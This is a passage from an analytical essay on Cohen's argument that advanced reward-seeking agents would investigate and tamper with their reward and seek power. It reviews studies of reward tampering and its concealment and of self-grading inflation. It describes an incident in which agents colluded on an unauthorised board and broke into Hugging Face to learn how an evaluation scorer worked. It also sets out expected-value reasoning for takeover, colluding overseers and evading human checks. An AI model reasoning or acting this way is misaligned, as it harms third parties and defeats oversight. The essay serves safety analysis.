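GPT-5 solved 92 per cent of the harder trials, and the adults solved 67 per cent. In the trials they solved, GPT-5 used about 10 tests on average and the adults about 11. Even a perfect investigator would need about five tests, because there are 32 possible combinations of objects and rule, and each yes-or-no result can at best halve the number remaining.

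Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers under the "all" rule. They define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The comparison is more informative about efficiency, since those people needed only 8.5 tests on average.

These results support premise 1 for a recent model, though only within a small set of hypotheses. Every participant chose between two rules at the end, so none had to invent a new kind of rule. An agent that has always explained its reward by the number on the box may have to invent one.

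In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues studied this problem with a similar machine whose rule changed partway through. They told their agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, about the "any" and "all" rules but not that a rule might change. They gave it a fixed plan for testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing its evidence and checking its answer. They also added a separate monitor, which used a smaller model to judge whether a reliable rule had stopped working and, if so, prompted the agent to look for a change.

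Over 1,085 trials, the plan accounted for 94 per cent of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor kept the agent from committing too early to the old rule. But the designers had written the monitor's suggestions in advance, so the agent could only learn of possibilities that people had already thought of. This limitation matters less for the proximal model, because a language model's training text probably includes discussion of reward tampering.

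In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) gave a GPT-5 Pro agent simulated physical systems and asked it to find their equations. The agent chose the starting conditions, observed what happened and wrote its own code to analyse the results. In some systems, it could observe only a few of the particles and had to infer how many others there were and where they started.

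The agent designed experiments that isolated individual effects. In a wave system, for example, it often launched several weak waves first, to keep effects that depend on wave strength from interfering, and then varied the strength to measure those effects. It made five attempts at each mechanical system and found the correct equation at least once for all but two of them.

Its failures resembled those in *Numberwang*. It sometimes committed early to one family of equations and did not reconsider when the fit was poor. It also struggled with systems unlike any in physics textbooks, which suggests that it was mostly recognising familiar laws. The agent did not have to give up any reward to run experiments, so the study bears on premise 1 but not on whether an agent would sacrifice reward to learn something.

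### Exploring too little and too much

Bandit problems test whether an agent will give up likely reward to gain information, because each play on an uncertain machine is a play not spent on the best one found so far. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied how language models fail to explore in these problems without further training. *TextBandit* (2025) describes tests of four small models that had to answer without written reasoning. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for the larger Qwen3-8B and 25.4 per cent for Phi-2. The models often stayed with an option they happened to try first.

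An option's name alone can stop a model from exploring. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. In the simplest version, each option's reward never varied, so trying each once would reveal the best.

Regret ran from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. A standard optimistic rule scored 0.15. Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 when the labels were random strings, but 0.79 when the worst option was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest". In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was more resistant, scoring 0.22 in the same test.

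The labels worked like a prior that the first two models used hardly any plays to check. Describing the reward to an agent as "the number on the box" might similarly discourage it from testing the proximal model, but Gemini's result shows that this protection would be fragile.

Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when all the rewards were negative. In that case the three options gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75, so the differences between them were the same as before. A rational agent that knew nothing about the scale would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. The models seem to have compared each reward with the range they expected and treated a positive number as good enough.

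Models can under-explore even when failed attempts don't reduce their reward. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. A model could measure the curve at 48 points, and only its best measurement counted. GPT-5 reached 72 per cent of the maximum, while a simple program reached 97 per cent by spreading 80 per cent of its measurements across the range and putting the rest near the best point so far.

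The models tended to find a moderate peak and use their remaining measurements around it. The researchers ran GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, but this doesn't fully explain the result, since GPT-5 mini did worse with reasoning than without it. Splitting the same number of measurements among several conversations helped. The researchers proved that splitting cannot improve on the best single strategy in these tasks, so the models' strategy must have been far from optimal.

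Premise 2 also requires an agent to choose informative tests, which is a different skill from drawing the right conclusion afterwards. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two skills with a game of four buttons. One button shows red nine times in ten, and the others show red half the time. A player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, earning nothing for the presses, and then has to name the odd button.

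Perfect play succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. People succeeded in about 61 per cent, and the best models did about as well. Several models drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people, but every model gathered less useful evidence. Letting models reason for longer reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but those from poor evidence by only 3.0. At least in this game, the models were closer to a Bayesian agent in updating their beliefs than in deciding what to test.

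An agent that values information rationally must also stop seeking it when it is no longer worth having. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that judge a source's results useless but keep querying it. Agents limited to 8 actions tended to answer at the eighth, and those limited to 16 tended to answer at the sixteenth. With the higher limit, they made about twice as many requests to a failing source but did not succeed more often. Telling the agents the stopping rule or the cost of each request did not fix the problem. Most of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

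*Calibrate-Then-Act* helps to explain why such agents don't adapt. In its version of Pandora's Box, one of three boxes contains a prize, and each look inside a box multiplies the final reward by γ. The best policy is to guess as soon as one box's probability exceeds γ. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the agent should guess immediately when γ is 0.6 but look first when γ is 0.9. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94 per cent of cases when the prompt gave it the probabilities and in 23 per cent when it did not. The 23 per cent partly reflects missing information, since no agent can apply the rule without knowing the probabilities, but the 94 per cent shows that even a small model can do the calculation.

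In a more realistic task, reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model to weigh the penalty for testing against the benefit. The model had to read a data file of unknown format, and it could either test the format first or run its code and see whether it worked. The penalty for each action varied, and the model was trained on a reward that included these penalties. It learned to always test first, even when running the code would have been the less penalised way to find out. This habit raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259.

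Training can teach better judgement in some settings. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* gives an example in which a model pays to inspect items before choosing one. Before training, it inspected all 14, at a cost of 134, and chose an item worth 93.29, for a net loss of 40.71. After training, it stopped after eight inspections, reasoning that a much better item was unlikely. Those inspections cost 27, and it chose the same item for a net gain of 66.29. This single example shows only that training can produce such reasoning.

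These studies make it hard to assume premise 2, because the same kind of model may explore too little in one task and too much in another. However, the evidence against the premise is limited, because it concerns much more advanced agents and most of the failures come from small models or models that newer ones have since outperformed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, resembles the unfamiliar video games in Cohen's argument. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that agents must explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan their actions without instructions. The score depends on the levels an agent completes and the number of actions it takes compared with people. Experiments use up actions, so an agent that tries everything loses credit even if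 it eventually wins.

People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*. In September, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent on what ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves.

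Better models explain much of this rise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact world models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. This skill is probably especially useful on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

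Memory also matters a lot. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on this harness, well above its best result on the standard one. The 99.9 per cent should not be compared with Sol's 7.8 per cent because the harnesses differ, though some news reports made that comparison.

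OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for Sol in July. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. An agent that forgets why it tried something may have to try it again. Some of the very low early scores therefore probably reflected poor memory more than an inability to form hypotheses.

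Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This figure probably comes from the runs with the Provider Adapter, since a model that scored 62.7 per cent would be unlikely to have beaten the median person on nearly every level.

ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence here that a current system has the ability premise 1 describes. Astra can work out what counts as success in an unfamiliar environment about as well as people can, and it wastes few actions doing so, which also gives some support to premise 2. But, as in Cohen's video games, it needs hypotheses only about what happens inside the game.

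### Reward that a model can control

A model can tamper with its reward without running an experiment, because it can read the program that computes the reward or because training has reinforced an action that inflates the reward.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early demonstration in which knowledge of the program played a part. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model could gain reward by agreeing with the user's political views, and in a later one, by changing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then placed the model in a setting it had never been trained in, where it could edit a version of its own code to get a much higher reward.

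The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times. Training the first model not to flatter users substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Training it to be harmless made no significant difference.

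The researchers had set the model up to consider tampering by telling it that it was in training and giving it a private space in which to plan. Anthropic therefore made no claim about how models of the time would behave in realistic conditions. The study shows that a model that has learned to cheat for one kind of reward can go on to tamper with the program that computes its reward. Because the researchers had put that program's code in front of the model, the study doesn't show that a model would give up any reward to find it.

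In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested the second route, in which training directly reinforces tampering. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. After each answer, the model graded its own work from 0 to 1.

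In one version, the model's reward was the grade it gave itself. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. A third version had the same external reward and no self-grading.

A short proof shows that a reward-maximising agent that grades itself, and receives that grade as its reward, should always give itself the full 1. If honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, the agent loses at least 1 − r with each honest step, whatever happens later, because it could have taken the full reward at that step and every later one. If r is 0.2, for example, it loses at least 0.8 each time.

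The models inflated their grades when those grades determined their reward. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under an external reward. Grades on the summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and about 0.37 came from making the grade the reward. In the review task, where the right answer is clearer, self-grading models inflated their grades by only about 0.20.

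Training can produce this result without the model forming a hypothesis about what determines its reward. Africa and Ting used a policy-gradient method, so if the grades a model gave itself varied by chance at first, training would make the higher grades more likely. Because the method reinforces the answer along with the grade, it probably also reinforced bad summaries that came with high grades, which would help explain the drop in accuracy. Mistral's accuracy in arithmetic stayed at about 0.75 while it inflated its grades, so a model can learn to tamper and still perform its task.

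Both studies show models exploiting control over their reward, but neither required an experiment in Cohen's sense. To test his prediction more directly, researchers could give an agent two plausible accounts of how its grader works, let it give up some reward to find out which is true, and then raise the amount it must give up. An agent that values information rationally would stop running the test once it had to give up more reward than it expected to gain from the answer. An agent with a fixed habit, like the model that always tested its file first, would make the same choice regardless of the amount.

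### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

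METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

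If that judgement is right, the incident comes closer to Cohen's prediction than the laboratory studies do. An agent that goes to great lengths to learn how the scorer works is trying to find out what determines its score, whereas one that steals an answer key already has a belief about what will be marked correct. This supports the part of premise 1 that is hardest to test with games, which is that a capable system would think about what produces its score without being asked to.

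However, a score is not necessarily a reward. Developers use evaluations to measure models, and the result need not affect training or anything else the agent values. The agents might have wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could raise their scores by any means, or so they could learn what counted as completing a difficult or unclear task. An agent that uses its score only as evidence of good work could also want to know what counts as completion.

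Habit is another possible explanation. Training on cybersecurity tasks rewards agents for getting into systems and looking for useful information. If information about the scorer had helped in earlier tasks, training could have strengthened the tendency to look for it, and the agents may have done so without weighing its value against the risk.

The evidence about motive is also limited. Guiomar and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can diverge from the process that produces its answers, so what the agents wrote may not fully explain what they did. The 700 participants also can't be counted as 700 independent decisions, since once a few agents had proposed the attack on the message board, others could have joined because it was the plan already available.

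The incident also differs from the paper test because the agents broke into a system to learn how a scorer works, which is more like opening the file that contains the reward program. This still fits a broad definition of an experiment, since the agents took some risk to get information. But it does not show that they held rival models of their reward and chose a test to distinguish between those models.

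The attack set back OpenAI, which paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). But an agent that runs only for the length of an evaluation has little future reward to lose if its developer shuts it down. The attack could therefore have put little of the agents' reward at risk, as premise 4 requires, even though it did serious harm to others. OpenAI also took a week after the attack ended to discover who was responsible, so being caught was neither certain nor immediate.

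Researchers could separate some of these explanations by repeating the evaluation in a closed simulation and giving the agents a complete description of the scorer at the start. If the agents had originally attacked to get that information, most of them should not attack this time. If they still did, habit or some other aim would be a better explanation. Researchers could also look for evidence of motive in whether the agents used the description to do the task or to fake the result.

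OpenAI has since built a test, informed by the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in normal use, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra is much better than Sol at investigating unfamiliar games, so in this comparison the more capable investigator stayed within its limits. However, the comparison is OpenAI's own, and it measures only whether the models went beyond the permitted target. It doesn't measure whether Astra considered how its score was produced, or what it would do if it could find out without leaving that target.

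## From testing reward to seeking power

An agent that adopts the proximal model may still earn the most reward by doing its ordinary task, because its owner will probably switch it off if it tampers openly. Cohen told Hear This Idea that even changing the memory cell that holds the reward would not bring near-perfect reward unless the agent also made sure people could never intervene.

He is right about near-perfect reward, but an agent might do better by accepting less. If it could raise its reading from 0.6 to 0.7 with no chance of detection, a takeover attempt would be worthwhile only if it yielded more than 0.7 a day on average. Whether tampering leads to takeover therefore depends on what the agent would gain, its chance of success and what it could lose.

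### The value of removing a tiny risk

Cohen's comet defence would cut the agent's risk of losing a million years of perfect reward from one in a million to one in 10 million. If a comet would eliminate all 365 million days of reward, the defence would save an average of about 330 days, so the agent would give up most of a year's reward to build it.

Discounting makes the defence much less valuable. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the agent's entire future is worth 100 days of full reward, and the same reduction in risk is worth about eight seconds. If the defence took ten years to build, its value would be practically zero. The agent would still prefer to build it if doing so gave up no reward. Cohen observed that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. Designers could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for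 the energy it uses. But if the penalty arrives through the same machinery as the rest of the reward, an agent that controls the machinery can remove it.

Capping reward at 1 doesn't give the agent a reason to stop either, because it can always try to make receiving 1 more likely. A cap matters more when the agent has to gamble.

### Gambling on a takeover

Suppose a takeover succeeds with probability s and brings 1.0 a day, while a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown. If the agent could otherwise earn 0.6 a day for as long as it cares about, it should attempt the takeover only if s is above 0.6. If its ordinary work earns 0.99 a day, s must be above 0.99. Without a cap on reward, a takeover that brought 1,000 a day would be worth attempting even if s were 0.001. The cap therefore discourages risky attempts, but not one that is nearly certain to succeed.

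This calculation assumes that the agent can keep working. Suppose instead that it counts rewards over a million years but expects its owner to replace it after ten. Honest work then earns 0.6 a day for only a hundred-thousandth of that period, so a takeover is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 6 in a million. On the last day before its replacement, the agent has very little reward left to lose. Developers routinely replace their models, so the threat of shutdown would do little to deter an agent with such a long horizon. The threat would be more effective against an agent that counts rewards only until its scheduled replacement.

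Preparation also takes time. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 a day instead of 0.6 while it prepares, and the takeover then has a 90 per cent chance of success. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the attempt is worthwhile only if preparation takes less than about 138 days. With a factor of 0.999, the limit is about 3.8 years. But if the agent can prepare without neglecting its task, it loses no reward, so discounting does not change how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

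### Whether the agent could win

Under premise 5, a takeover is probably possible because nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules it out. That is a large inference. For example, nobody has proved that an ordinary computer cannot factor very large numbers quickly, but few cryptographers would conclude that it probably can. Cohen could answer that someone might conceivably find such a proof, so the premise doesn't apply. But then it is hard to tell when the premise does apply, since people rarely know in advance which proofs they could find.

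Small groups have seized control of countries, so a takeover on that scale is possible. But one of the podcast's hosts pointed out that large groups of capable people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that doing so would be very hard.

Premise 6 assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one in any game it could win, but starting positions also matter. The best chess player in the world would probably lose to a competent amateur if she began with only a king and a pawn, even though she could win if the amateur blundered badly. People start with control of the power stations, the armies and the off switch. The agent's main advantage is that it can choose when to act, so it could gather resources before people knew they were competing with it.

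In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that premise 6 amounts to the claim that "dangerous AI" is a coherent concept. Since he defines such an AI by its ability to take over the world, the premise is close to true by definition. He says that anyone who doubts that developers will ever build one should raise the probability that no such agent ever runs. His deliberately optimistic estimates are a 15 per cent chance that premise 5 fails for at least 10 per cent of the relevant agents, and a 5 per cent chance that premise 6 fails for at least 1 per cent of them.

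Cohen also doubts that two common safeguards would hold. Designers can build an agent that never expects anyone to press its off switch, so that it doesn't try to prevent this. But it could still start a "helper agent" that secures its reward and keeps running after the original is off. Designers could also have a person check every action before the agent takes it. Cohen thinks this adds basically no safety, because an agent seeking power would already have to choose actions that don't look suspicious. His objection is persuasive if the agent can reliably predict what people will find suspicious. A less capable agent would make mistakes, and a check that lowered its chance of success from 70 to 50 per cent would be enough to deter the agent that gets a reward of 0.6 for doing its task.

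A commenter on the essay could see how the six premises lead to tampering, but not how they lead to catastrophe without further assumptions. At least two more seem necessary. The agent must care about rewards far enough ahead to make a takeover worthwhile, and it must do better by dispossessing people than by leaving them alone. An agent that guards against one-in-a-million risks to its reward should also consider the risk of starting a war. If leaving people their farmland added one in 10 million to its risk of losing reward, and taking the land added one in a million, it should leave the land alone. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion requires an agent so powerful that fighting people would put its reward at less risk than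 living with them.

### Several advanced agents

Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea that using some advanced agents to restrain others would fail, because the overseers would also take control of their own rewards if they could. A more capable agent could offer to run a program that takes over the world and secures perfect reward for all of them. The overseers would only have to keep quiet, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. He expects two equally capable agents to cooperate too, since a single defence against comets would protect both their rewards.

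One host suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting another. Cohen thought this would be unstable, because one of the two would eventually gain an advantage. For example, if both worked by persuading people, the one that lost people's trust would lose most of its influence.

His offer to the overseers is weak because an agent that always has a use for more energy should break its promise once they can no longer stop it, and take their energy too. An overseer that foresaw this would not expect perfect reward from the deal. An overseer that receives a reward of 0.6 a day for honest oversight should accept only if it thinks the chance of lasting perfect reward is above 60 per cent. Designers could raise that threshold to 95 per cent by giving a reward of 0.95 a day to any agent that reports such an offer, though they would need a way to detect false reports.

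Equally powerful agents are in a better position to make a deal, because each can punish the other for breaking it. They might also influence each other without offering a deal. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* argues that agents that learn their goals from human feedback may have incentives to manipulate one another's reward functions to change how the others behave. This could leave people with several agents working against them, or with agents that sabotage each other. Neither outcome is safe, but agents that sabotage each other would not be cooperating as Cohen predicts.

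### Incentives to tamper

An agent can have an incentive to tamper with its reward before it has run any test. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram of the agent's decisions, the variables those decisions affect and the resulting rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. If no path of arrows leads from a decision through a variable to a reward, influencing that variable cannot be an instrumental goal. If there is such a path, influencing the variable might be an instrumental goal, but the diagram alone cannot establish that it is.

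In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. With two diamonds and three rocks, its reward is −1. If it rewrote the reward program to count rocks as diamonds, it would get 5, which they call reward function tampering. If it instead showed the sensor a picture of ten diamonds, it would get 10. This is input tampering, as is hanging paper in front of the camera.

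*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a design principle called current-RF optimisation, which avoids reward function tampering. The agent evaluates every plan with its current reward function. It therefore still values two diamonds and three rocks at −1, no matter how it might rewrite the program, so it gains nothing by rewriting it. The picture of ten diamonds still attracts the agent, because the current function would return 10 for it.

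Everitt and colleagues propose further designs against input tampering. Cohen objects in his essay that these require a known environment, so designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. If they lack such a model, he expects a current-RF optimiser to create other agents that gain power and supply the optimiser with the inputs its reward function scores highest.

The incentive depends on what would increase reward, not on what the agent believes. Premises 1 to 4 describe one way an agent could discover the incentive, and Everitt and colleagues deliberately don't specify how it would do so.

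### Arguments for power-seeking without a test

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it, and considers how four ideal agents would use one. An agent that wants reward would set its reward to 1, one with a goal defined by its observations would fake those observations, and one that wants to predict its inputs would make them predictable. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, would avoid constant use of the box, since faked inputs would teach it nothing about the world outside.

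Let p be the probability that the agent gives to having a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it can get without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), if the agent could earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

p > 1 / (2 − r).

For r = 0.6, this is about 71 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to give the box the probability their argument needs, so their argument starts roughly where Cohen's experiment ends.

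Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, which means the agent can die. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that sets its reward to zero. The best reward-seeking agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, so survival doesn't have to involve taking over the world.

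Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, traces a more general argument, which does not mention rewards, to Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom's thesis is that some things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Cohen's essay gives the unusual example of a proposed safety measure that rewards an agent for keeping the starting state of the world within reach, so that people can undo what it has done. Cohen points out that control over the world would help the agent achieve this goal too.

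Alexander Turner and his co-authors gave a mathematical version in 2021. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in that state and V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can get from there. The expectation E is over possible reward functions. Suppose every state has a reward drawn evenly from 0 to 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5. A junction that leads to a choice of three permanent states has a power of 0.75, because the best of three random rewards averages 0.75.

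Turner and his co-authors prove theorems that compare the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. In a simple case with one shutdown state and 99 other permanent states, all with different rewards, shutdown is best in only 1 per cent of the assignments. They conclude from results like this that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

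Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI combines six claims about the period up to 2070. Powerful AI agents will become feasible, and developers will have strong incentives to build them. Building aligned agents, which pursue the goals people intend, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people, this will grow until all of humanity is disempowered, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith initially put the probability that all six claims are true at about 5 per cent, an estimate he described as highly unstable.

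The table compares what each argument requires of the agent as an investigator.

| Argument | World model | Doubt about the source of reward | Valuing information | Cheap experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's six premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delusion box | Yes | Some, about whether the box exists | Not for reward seekers | No, exploration is already over |
| Omohundro and Bostrom | Enough to see what would help | No | No | No |
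| Turner's theorems | Not explicitly, but the agent acts optimally | No | No | No |
| Carlsmith's report | Yes, including an understanding of people | No | No | No |

Only Cohen's argument depends on an experiment, but he acknowledged on the podcast that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power. If its reward depended on how good the world was, it might take control to make sure everything went well. In the magic-box example, this would be good by definition. The experiment therefore affects what the agent does with power more than whether it seeks power. It explains how an agent with a perfect measure of success could still end up working against people.

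### Objections to the arguments for power-seeking

Thorstad objects that these arguments establish too little. Power may help an agent achieve many of its goals, but the agent may not sacrifice its other goals to get it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe must show that an agent would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity.

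This objection has less force against Cohen's agent, which cares only about reward and so has no scruples to weigh against the gain. But Cohen's argument then depends on training producing such an agent, which Turner disputes.

Thorstad also doubts that developers will build agents with goals bad enough to be dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. He discusses Stuart Russell's hypothetical AI that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in everyone alive to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can understand an instruction better than Russell's hypothetical AI, but it is weak evidence about how a model would act. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a month after Thorstad's paper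 could presumably also have explained why breaking into a company's systems is wrong.

He challenges Turner's theorems with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If there are enough of these states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour Dreamland over the rest of the world. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, in which case the number of states reveals little about its preferences.

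A defender of the theorems could reply that nobody assigns rewards to states at random, so the result was only a rough guide to what trained agents will want. Thorstad would agree, since he also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if someone shuffled them. Cohen's argument is unaffected by this dispute because it does not count reward functions. His agent gets no reward from shutdown and more from almost anything else. If designers gave the agent a reward of 1.0 a day for counting sheep, it would go to Dreamland willingly but would then want to protect that reward.

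The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also found that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. According to Thorstad, however, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. He adds that wanting to keep an option open is different from wanting to make it as secure as possible. Cohen's agent wants as much security as possible, because each increase raises its expected reward.

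In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because it is not always possible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Cohen is concerned with such agents, so Tarsney's doubts apply mainly to weaker systems.

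### Damage from the experiment itself

In Cohen's account, the harm comes from what the agent does with the result of its test. In Russell's cancer example, the trials themselves harm people, and would do so even if no treatment worked and the AI were not seeking power. An AI would need extraordinary capabilities to induce tumours in everyone alive, but much weaker ones to run an unauthorised trial on a hundred patients.

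Tests of reward can do the same kind of damage. Under Premise 4, the agent loses little reward by running a test, but the premise doesn't limit the harm to anyone else. Suppose an agent can black out its camera only by cutting the power to a building, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone who relies on a medical device. At p = 0.5 and with 1,000 days left after the test, the agent expects to gain 200 in reward from the answer and lose 0.6 by running the test. Neither figure includes the risk to the person. If 10,000 agents ran the same test, they would injure about ten people.

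This harm does not require premises 5 and 6. An agent that counts only the next week of rewards has no time to take over the world, but at p = 0.5 it would still run the test, because in just over three days the answer would make up for the reward lost to testing. The injuries would also occur if the proximal model turned out to be false and every agent went straight back to its task.

An agent can cause such damage even without forming a hypothesis. When a host of Hear This Idea raised the harm trial and error could do, Cohen agreed that releasing randomly altered policies into the real world might cause collateral damage, but he did not want to dismiss such methods altogether, because developers might find better ways to choose the alterations. The destruction theorem describes an extreme case, in which an agent that never stops exploring eventually causes every disaster that stays within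 its reach.

Designers can reduce this danger by testing agents in closed simulations or by lowering their reward for any damage that someone notices. Having a person check each action is also more useful here than against an agent secretly seeking power, because an agent that has not considered who depends on the building's electricity has no reason to disguise its plan to cut it off.
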